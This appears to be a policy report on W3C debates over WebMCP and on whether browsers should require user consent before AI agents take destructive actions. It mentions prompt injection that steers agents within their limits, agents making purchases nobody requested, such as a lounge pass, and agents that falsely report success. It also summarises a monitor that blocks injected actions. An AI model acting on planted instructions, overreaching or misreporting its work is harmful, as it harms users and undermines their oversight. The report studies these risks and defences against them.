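A participant in the November 2025 session, listed in the W3C minutes as "zcorpan", suggested that the user approve access to a service such as Gmail at the start of a task, with the agent logged out of everything else. That would keep an agent shopping for shoes out of the user's email. It would not have helped in Anthropic's inbox test, because the agent needed the mailbox to do its job. Permission for that task would have had to limit what the agent could do as well as which site it could use.

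People may pay more attention to a plan than to a series of single steps. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. The higher rate suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't measure safety, because many of those who rejected a plan may simply have wanted a better one.

Rules that people set in advance have done less well. Before the simulated day began, some of Yan's participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions the agent asked them about. Overall, they blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who set no rules and were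 asked about every action.

The approval rate may be higher partly because people who chose "never" for a category didn't see any prompts for it. That can't explain why the group blocked less overall. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's participants reported a similar sense of control in all versions of the study.

A task-scoped grant could be stricter than these rules because it would depend on what the user had asked for. In Yan's study, the user wanted a ride to the airport, and the agent also tried to buy a $25 lounge pass. A rule about spending money covers both purchases, whereas a grant for the ride would exclude the pass without a prompt. But it is hard to turn a request in ordinary language into limits that software can apply. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed five commercial agents and 21 proposals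 for letting users control agents' permissions, and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

### Manipulation within the limits

Limits can also apply to every task, whatever the user has approved. A participant in the November 2025 session, listed as "aaj", proposed two layers. An "outer envelope", fixed in code, would determine which sites an agent may act on for a given request and where it may use saved passwords or card details. Chrome's origin limits are one such boundary. An "inner envelope" would cover the actions permitted within the outer one, and checks by a model might be good enough there in many cases.

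Another participant, identified in the minutes only as "mt_hates_irc", objected that manipulation can succeed within any such limits. Suppose a user sets a maximum of €60 for a jumper. A shop could use prompt injection, or just persuasive marketing, to make the agent choose one for €58 when one for €40 would have suited the user better. The agent stays on an approved site and within the budget, so no limit stops it. Marketing affects people differently, but a trick that works on a widely used agent could affect all its users. The participant thought this would turn a single weakness into "a business opportunity".

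"aaj" agreed but thought it was a different and less frightening problem than a shop that could read the user's email. This seems right for purchases, where a price limit caps the loss, but it is less reassuring for deletions. A limit of 50 messages doesn't cap the damage in the same way, because an attacker may want the agent to delete only one, such as a job offer or evidence in a dispute.

People can be manipulated too. *SusBench* (2025) compares 29 people with five agents on websites that contained dark patterns, which are designs that steer users into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. The people avoided 67.5% of them, and the best agent, which used GPT-5, avoided 68.3%. Newer models may do better. But the objection was that agents might all fall for the same tricks, and an average can't show whether they do.

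In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had participants do eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's agent Operator. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, oversight helped people avoid manipulative designs, but it also narrowed their attention and increased their mental effort.

Software can catch some manipulation within the limits if it tracks where information came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files an agent has read and what it has copied from them, without relying on the agent's own account. The monitor compares each proposed action with the user's instructions and blocks the action if it violates them or if there isn't enough evidence to tell. In 120 attacks on each of two small open models, unsafe actions that went through fell from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also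 completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

When part of its record was missing, the monitor recognised fewer attacks, and agents completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks because the monitor blocked whatever it couldn't assess. A browser's record would often be incomplete, since a browser can't follow data through a website's server or another program on the computer.

### Undo periods and notice afterwards

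An undo period doesn't depend on anyone reading a prompt. In the worked example, about two of the five harmful actions go through even with good flagging and attentive users. If those two are deletions on a service that keeps deleted messages for 30 days, the user can still reverse them during that time.

The agent must not be able to end the recovery period itself. If it can move messages to the bin and then empty the bin, the bin gives the user no protection. A browser or mail service could let agents move messages to the bin freely but ask the user before an agent empties it. The user would see far fewer prompts, and each one would concern a permanent loss.

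Serge Egelman's session at W3C's 2022 permissions workshop covered a study in which people worried most about unexpected costs and embarrassing disclosures to people they knew. They generally didn't mind things they could stop or undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action and warn more strongly when recovery would be difficult.

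Undo is less useful for messages and purchases. A mail service can hold an outgoing message for a few seconds, but a user who has left the agent to work alone won't be watching to cancel it.

To use an undo period, people first have to notice that something went wrong. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) found that agents typically worked from start to finish while users inspected only the final result. A user looking at a tidied inbox could easily miss that the agent had deleted a contract along with 299 newsletters.

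People may not realise how little they are checking. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports interviews and other preliminary research with 12 people. They could recall times when they had supervised an agent less closely, but might not have noticed the lapse as it happened. A useful notice of what the agent did would start with permanent deletions, messages sent and money spent, and link to a way to reverse each one where possible. A list of every click would probably not help much. The notice should draw on a record kept by the browser or the website, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may report success.

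### How much time a prompt costs

The fastest agents finish a simple task in less time than some people need to read a prompt. The *WindTunnel benchmark run* (nekuda, 2026) compares agents that use WebMCP tools with agents that read screenshots or the structure of the page, over 2,352 runs of 49 tasks on eight sites. Agents with WebMCP succeeded in 97% of attempts, compared with 84% to 94% for the other approaches. They were three to four times faster and cost between a third and an eleventh as much.

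nekuda is a company with a view on the matter. Idan Levin, who called the benchmark his company's work, cited it in W3C TAG's review while arguing for WebMCP. The individual results are public, and they are less one-sided than the headline on the tasks closest to this debate. On four transactions of eight to 15 steps, such as booking an appointment, WebMCP methods solved 15 of 20 combinations of task and method, and the others solved 16. WebMCP's advantage there was in speed and cost. Four tasks are too few to settle which approach is more reliable, and the benchmark measures whether agents finished the job, not whether they did anything the user would have refused.

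One of the four tasks was to book a consultation and then cancel it. A GPT-based agent using WebMCP took a median of 14 seconds and cost about 3 cents, while one working from screenshots took 185 seconds and cost about 48 cents. Both succeeded in all six attempts.

Neither agent had to wait for a person to approve the cancellation. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each decision when they approved every action, while the median for Hossain and colleagues' fullest prompt was 33 seconds. Adding 33 seconds to the WebMCP run would lengthen it from 14 seconds to 47, still only about a quarter of the time needed when working from screenshots. Tool calls are therefore fast enough to leave plenty of time to ask about a single important action.

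That calculation assumes the user is there to answer. If the agent reaches the cancellation at midnight and the user is asleep, the task waits until morning, however quickly the tool would have run.

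## Where browser makers and standards reviewers stand

A standard requiring browsers to ask for the user's consent before an agent takes a destructive action would need the support of competing browser makers. So far, Google, Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla have argued mainly about WebMCP, and much less about whether to require consent in this way. The two questions are separate, so a company could support WebMCP and leave consent to the agent, or oppose WebMCP and still want every browser to ask before an agent deletes mail.

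| Party | WebMCP | Consent enforced by a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Co-author, running a public trial | Trial notice leaves consent to agents, but one of its engineers has supported a requirement |
| Microsoft | Co-author, running a trial in Edge | Its engineers have raised worries on both sides |
| Apple | Opposed it in June 2026 | Has raised consent as a concern, without proposing a rule |
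| Mozilla | Interested, official position pending | No stated position |
| TAG | Sees its value but has concerns, review unfinished | No joint view, but some members want WebMCP to follow the web's permission model |

### Why Google and Microsoft want tools

Farolino (2026) told the TAG on 6 August that Google and Microsoft had found their own assistants worked much better with tools than by operating pages, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all settled on a similar approach in MCP. He also noted that although Mac apps are known for being accessible, Apple's Siri operates them only through App Intents, an interface that lets an app offer its actions to other software.

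Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, has reported similar results. In *Why WebMCP matters*, Weiss (2026) writes that Shopify's checkout team completed all 60 attempts with WebMCP and 56 of 60 with ordinary browser automation. WebMCP was also 2.7 times faster.

Farolino's figures for tool registrations in Chrome's trial are uncertain. His comment gives 20,000 form-based registrations, but according to the minutes in the W3C TAG record, he reported "a couple million" at a meeting the day before, roughly a hundred times as many. The emailed copy of his comment doesn't contain the figures, so he seems to have added them later. Even at the higher count, JavaScript tools would still far outnumber form-based ones. But neither count shows how many tools delete or buy things, so the figures don't establish whether the "consequential" hint should be off by default, a question the group had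 hoped the trial would answer.

Chromium's trial notice leaves safeguards to agents, although Johann Hofmann of Google had suggested in December 2025 that the draft could make consent mandatory. At the August meeting with the TAG, Sarah Drasner said that labels such as the read-only hint still depend on the agent to act on them.

Microsoft's engineers have worried that an agent in an extension might skip consent checks, and that a standard might push websites to ask for consent too often. The company's documentation, *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026, updated 2 December), promotes tools as a way to describe actions explicitly and keep them visible on the page. It also warns that WebMCP "doesn't prevent an agent from interacting with the site's other controls", so an agent could try those controls if the browser refused a tool call.

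### Apple's case for better HTML

WebKit opposed WebMCP on 11 June 2026. Mike Wyrzykowski, who wrote WebKit's comment, argued that when an agent has trouble using a site, the page's markup is at fault. Grigsby (2026), in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*, quotes WebKit's preferred remedy of improving HTML and ARIA, the attributes that tell screen readers what each part of a page is for. This would help people who use assistive technology as well as agents.

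Osman (2026), in *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility*, gives an example of what could go wrong when an agent's tool bypasses the web page. An `addToCart` tool in WebMCP's documentation contacts the shop's server directly. If the shop's "Add to cart" button doesn't work with a keyboard, the agent can still buy things but a person who relies on a keyboard can't. The shop also loses a reason to fix the button, because it no longer causes agents to fail.

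Osman nevertheless thinks markup has limits. Markup can label an origin field, a date picker and a passenger counter, but it has no single element for booking a flight from Berlin to Amsterdam for one adult and two infants. Google asked WebKit whether it would accept a version of WebMCP based only on forms, and what changes would make the JavaScript version acceptable. WebKit had not answered when Osman wrote in mid-June.

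Gustafson's *WebMCP Should Prioritize People over Agents* reports that WebKit, in its objections, stressed consent, security and human oversight where tools act in signed-in sessions, especially in the background, with no tab open and nobody present. These concerns are reasons to be careful with WebMCP, but WebKit could address them in several ways, including by not supporting background tools.

WebKit also argues that an agent is in effect assistive technology, so it should use a site as the user would, and the site should not treat it differently. By that reasoning, a mail service couldn't add a confirmation only for agents. It would have to ask everyone for confirmation or leave that to the browser or the agent.

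Someone who uses a screen reader still decides which message to delete, whereas an AI agent may make that choice itself. Browsers therefore have good reason to treat agents differently from assistive technology when handling deletions, even if websites shouldn't.

A new HTML attribute for buttons that delete something permanently could also help browsers recognise destructive actions. A browser could read the attribute before an agent clicked the button. WebMCP's hints don't allow this because they apply only to tools. Weiss has argued that describing everything a shop's tools do in HTML would take years and still leave gaps. A consent rule might need only one or two labels, though it would still depend on websites to add them.

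Weiss also disagrees with WebKit about hiding agents from websites. A tool call reveals that software is acting, but websites can already detect and block bots. Weiss is more worried that sites will mistake a customer's agent for an unwanted bot because it doesn't behave like a person. He wants a way for servers to know that a human or a trusted agent is involved.

### Mozilla's undecided position

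Mozilla has been more open to WebMCP. In June one of its reviewers proposed a neutral position, to be revisited once there was evidence of how websites used the interface. In August Farolino told the TAG that Mozilla agreed agents seemed to need something beyond HTML and specifically supported the JavaScript version. In October he was working with Mozilla on what he called "the necessary API changes to gain their support".

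That account comes from one of WebMCP's developers, and Mozilla may yet qualify it. On 5 November the unofficial guide *WebMCP* still listed both Firefox's and Safari's positions as under discussion. The Safari listing may be out of date, given WebKit's public opposition, or Apple may not have settled its position.

Mozilla's support matters because Chrome and Edge are both built on Chromium, so they might not count as independent implementations. If W3C asked for two, as it does for Secure Payment Confirmation, Google and Microsoft might need Firefox or Safari to adopt WebMCP too. The TAG's review is labeled "Missing: Multi-stakeholder support", and Farolino hoped a new position from Mozilla would change that.

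This gives Mozilla a chance to ask for stronger consent rules in return for its support. Farolino's comments don't mention consent among the changes under discussion. The closest Mozilla has come to asking for such rules is Benjamin VanderSloot's wish for a guarantee that users would see any request made during a tool call.

### The TAG's review

Marcos Cáceres, a member of the TAG, opened its review of WebMCP on 11 June, before the developers were ready to request one. He told the TAG that WebMCP might affect the web's architecture more than anything he had seen, "and quite naively so". He had also contributed to WebKit's position, so his criticism there and in the TAG shouldn't count as two independent objections.

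Other members were less opposed. Christian Liebel liked the proposal. Matthew Atkinson had serious concerns but wondered whether the TAG could suggest a smaller version that people could try safely. Ehsan Toreini expected attackers to exploit WebMCP, but thought WebMCP would happen anyway and that the TAG should steer it. In July, members also questioned how much the proposal explained about authorisation, including what an agent should do when it reaches a login prompt.

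Two comments at a September meeting came closest to addressing browser consent. Cáceres said that "the permissioning layer is still missing" and that WebMCP's developers knew it. Luke Warlow suggested encouraging the developers to stay "within the permission model for the web".

Cáceres and Warlow both favoured a role for the browser, but neither specified whether it should ask before each destructive action. Storing the user's permission instead would follow the web's model but would not protect an inbox from a planted email.

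By October the TAG was debating how to label its conclusion. Some members disliked "satisfied with concerns", because another group had once seen the word "satisfied" and ignored the concerns. Liebel suggested a new label for concerns that should not block the work. Farolino asked the TAG to wait for Mozilla's updated position and for W3C's annual meeting in Dublin.

On 26 October Liebel posted an interim comment instead of a final review. The TAG saw value in WebMCP's attempt to make agents faster and more reliable, but listed concerns that "ought to be addressed before WebMCP ships":

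- Websites might offer functions to agents that people can't reach.
- Developers might have less reason to make their pages accessible.
- Success would still depend on the model and on the language of each tool's description.
- The web platform would start to rely on JSON Schema, a format for describing data that W3C doesn't control.
- The name suggests a closer relationship to MCP than actually exists.

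Consent is not on that list. The TAG plans to address the wider problems of agentic browsing, including security, privacy and the delegation of a user's identity, in a separate Finding (a document setting out its view on an architectural issue). Consent for destructive actions would fit there better than in a review of one interface, because agents can delete things with or without WebMCP.

The drawback of keeping the Finding separate from the interim comment is that WebMCP's developers could address every item in the comment and still release the feature without browser-mediated consent. Liebel wrote that the Finding's concerns would also be relevant to WebMCP, but Chrome doesn't have to wait for the Finding.

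### What the privacy and security groups have asked for

In February 2026 Tom Jones warned on the mailing list of W3C's security specialists that WebMCP would make any conforming browser "a privacy / security nightmare". Hofmann (2026) replied that a separate document covered the main risks and offered to discuss them. Simone Onofri, who leads security work at W3C, put WebMCP on the agenda for 17 February. In Chromium's *Ready for Developer Testing*, Hofmann called it an early prototype and promised to involve the TAG.

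Di Maio pointed out that the security section of the 27 February draft contained only a reminder that linked to the separate document. Browser makers therefore had no binding text on consent or on how to handle malicious instructions in a tool's description.

The privacy group discussed WebMCP in July but ran out of time. Its review, the security review and Onofri's threat model were all unfinished on 20 August. Nick Doty, who chairs the privacy group, raised problems directly with WebMCP's developers. In September, Lola Odelola drew the TAG's attention to one of these, issue 313, in which Doty objected that the developers had not provided mitigations for some of the security and privacy risks.

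A threat model can list unwanted deletion as a danger without specifying who must prevent it. Issue 313 concerns the next step, providing a defence. That could be a browser prompt for deletions, or a limit on what the agent can disclose to a shopping tool that asks whether a customer is pregnant. Doty's complaint therefore supports adding protections to the standard, but not necessarily a consent prompt in every case.

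### A new working group after Dublin

Participants in the Dublin meetings agreed more on where to continue the work than on WebMCP. De Vries reported broad consensus on forming an Agentic Web Working Group. Jeffrey Yasskin had told the TAG in September that Philippe Le Hegaret was trying to set up a group to help web pages communicate with agentic browsers.

Opponents of WebMCP have reasons to welcome this. According to the June minutes (W3C, 2026), Farolino said Apple's early feedback was to move away from the current group. VanderSloot said Mozilla had no strong opinion about the venue but thought it made sense for the work to advance. In July, Cáceres asked for a multi-day workshop, followed by a new group to define the problem before choosing a solution.

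The group's charter, which defines its scope, could make consent part of its work from the start. Le Hegaret's paper for Dublin proposed pairing requirements for agents with requirements for users, and recommended specific actions for the security and privacy groups. These were early recommendations for discussion, and agreement to form a group doesn't mean its members will agree on a consent rule.

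### One rule for every browser

W3C (2026) published slides from an April event in which Ye Jiaming compared Claude Code, Cursor, OpenClaw and Comet. All four followed roughly the same pattern, in which the agent performs ordinary actions freely but a person confirms sensitive ones. Each company had built its own version.

A common rule would let users expect the same protection when they changed browsers. It would also make testing easier for websites. Weiss notes that developers can test their tools with a plain language model, but not with the complete agents that customers use, which include security checks around the model. If every browser held certain calls for approval, developers could at least test that part once for all browsers.

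Small browser makers could follow published steps and use shared tests instead of designing a consent system themselves. This advantage depends on keeping the rule simple. If a browser needed an advanced model to recognise destructive clicks, Google could meet the requirement far more easily than a small competitor.

Chromium's trial notice rates the risk from other browsers not adopting WebMCP as low, because the interface only adds to what browser extensions can do. That is reasonable for a feature that makes agents faster, since websites still work without it. But if Apple never supports WebMCP, a consent rule that covers only WebMCP tools will not protect people who use agents in Safari. A rule for every browser may therefore have to be separate from WebMCP and cover clicks as well as tool calls.

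#### Would an early rule freeze a bad design?

Agents are changing quickly, so a rule written in 2026 might suit them badly by 2028. A discussion document from a W3C Community Group warns that early adoption could make WebMCP's current design "effectively permanent". Nabors describes a campaign by OpenAI, Google, Cloudflare, Shopify and others in September to persuade developers to add WebMCP to their sites while its design was still changing.

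Waiting can also make a design hard to change, because relaxing a requirement is usually easier than adding one. Existing checkouts kept working when Payment Request stopped requiring a recent click, but adding that requirement to notification requests would have broken nearly all of those requests. If thousands of sites and agents are built assuming that tool calls never pause, browser makers will find it hard to introduce a pause later.

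WebMCP's developers could reduce both risks by specifying early that a browser may pause or refuse any tool call, and how it reports a refusal. Websites and agents would then have to handle interruptions from the start, and browser makers could decide later which actions to interrupt.

#### Who would gain from the rule?

A consent rule would affect only the browsers that follow it, and agents can reach websites in other ways. Until something goes wrong, users may prefer a browser that finishes the task without requiring consent, which could put more careful companies at a disadvantage.

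Browser makers that enforce consent may also favour their own agents. Chrome could ask users to confirm every deletion by the ChatGPT or Claude extension but let more of Gemini's deletions through, relying on Gemini's own checks. Google might have a security reason for each decision, since it knows much more about its own agent, but users would see Gemini finish tasks faster than its rivals.

Weiss reports that the WebMCP group decided to support agents in browsers, extensions and web pages. That gives rival agents access to tools but doesn't guarantee that browsers will interrupt every agent equally often. A standard could require the same confirmations for the same actions, whoever made the agent. A browser could apply this rule to tool calls without identifying the agent, because every call passes through the browser. Equal treatment would be harder for clicks and scripts, because a browser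 often can't tell which extensions are agents.

### Putting users first

W3C has a principle for resolving conflicts like these, called the priority of constituencies. It puts users' needs first, followed by those of website authors, browser makers and specification writers, then theoretical purity, and it doesn't mention agents.

Grigsby and Gustafson use the principle to support WebKit. They argue that the web should improve for people before it improves for agents, and that agents should not come before the people they serve. In the August discussion with the TAG, Drasner wanted website authors to have a voice, and Odelola reminded her that authors come after users. Farolino replied that WebMCP was an attempt to put users first.

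Léonie Watson, who chairs W3C's board and uses a screen reader, is a good example for WebMCP's supporters. Osman recounts her description of an assistant that lets her search for clothes, ask about them and add them to her basket by voice. It was close to the only way she could shop for clothes independently. A faster and more reliable agent would benefit her, not just an AI company. Any consent prompt would also have to work with a screen reader, or it could take away the independence the agent had given her.

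The principle helps answer some objections to a consent rule. A shop may not want customers to reconsider at the checkout, and a browser maker may not want the cost of building another prompt, but neither reason should outweigh protecting users. W3C's *Web User Agents* (2026), a draft note from the TAG, goes further, saying that the duties browsers and similar software owe their users should be part of the standards they implement. That favours a platform rule over leaving each company to decide.

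The ranking is less helpful when one user has conflicting needs. The same person may want an agent to clear an inbox overnight without interruptions, but also want to be certain that it won't delete a contract. Putting users first doesn't determine how often the browser should ask for consent in this case.
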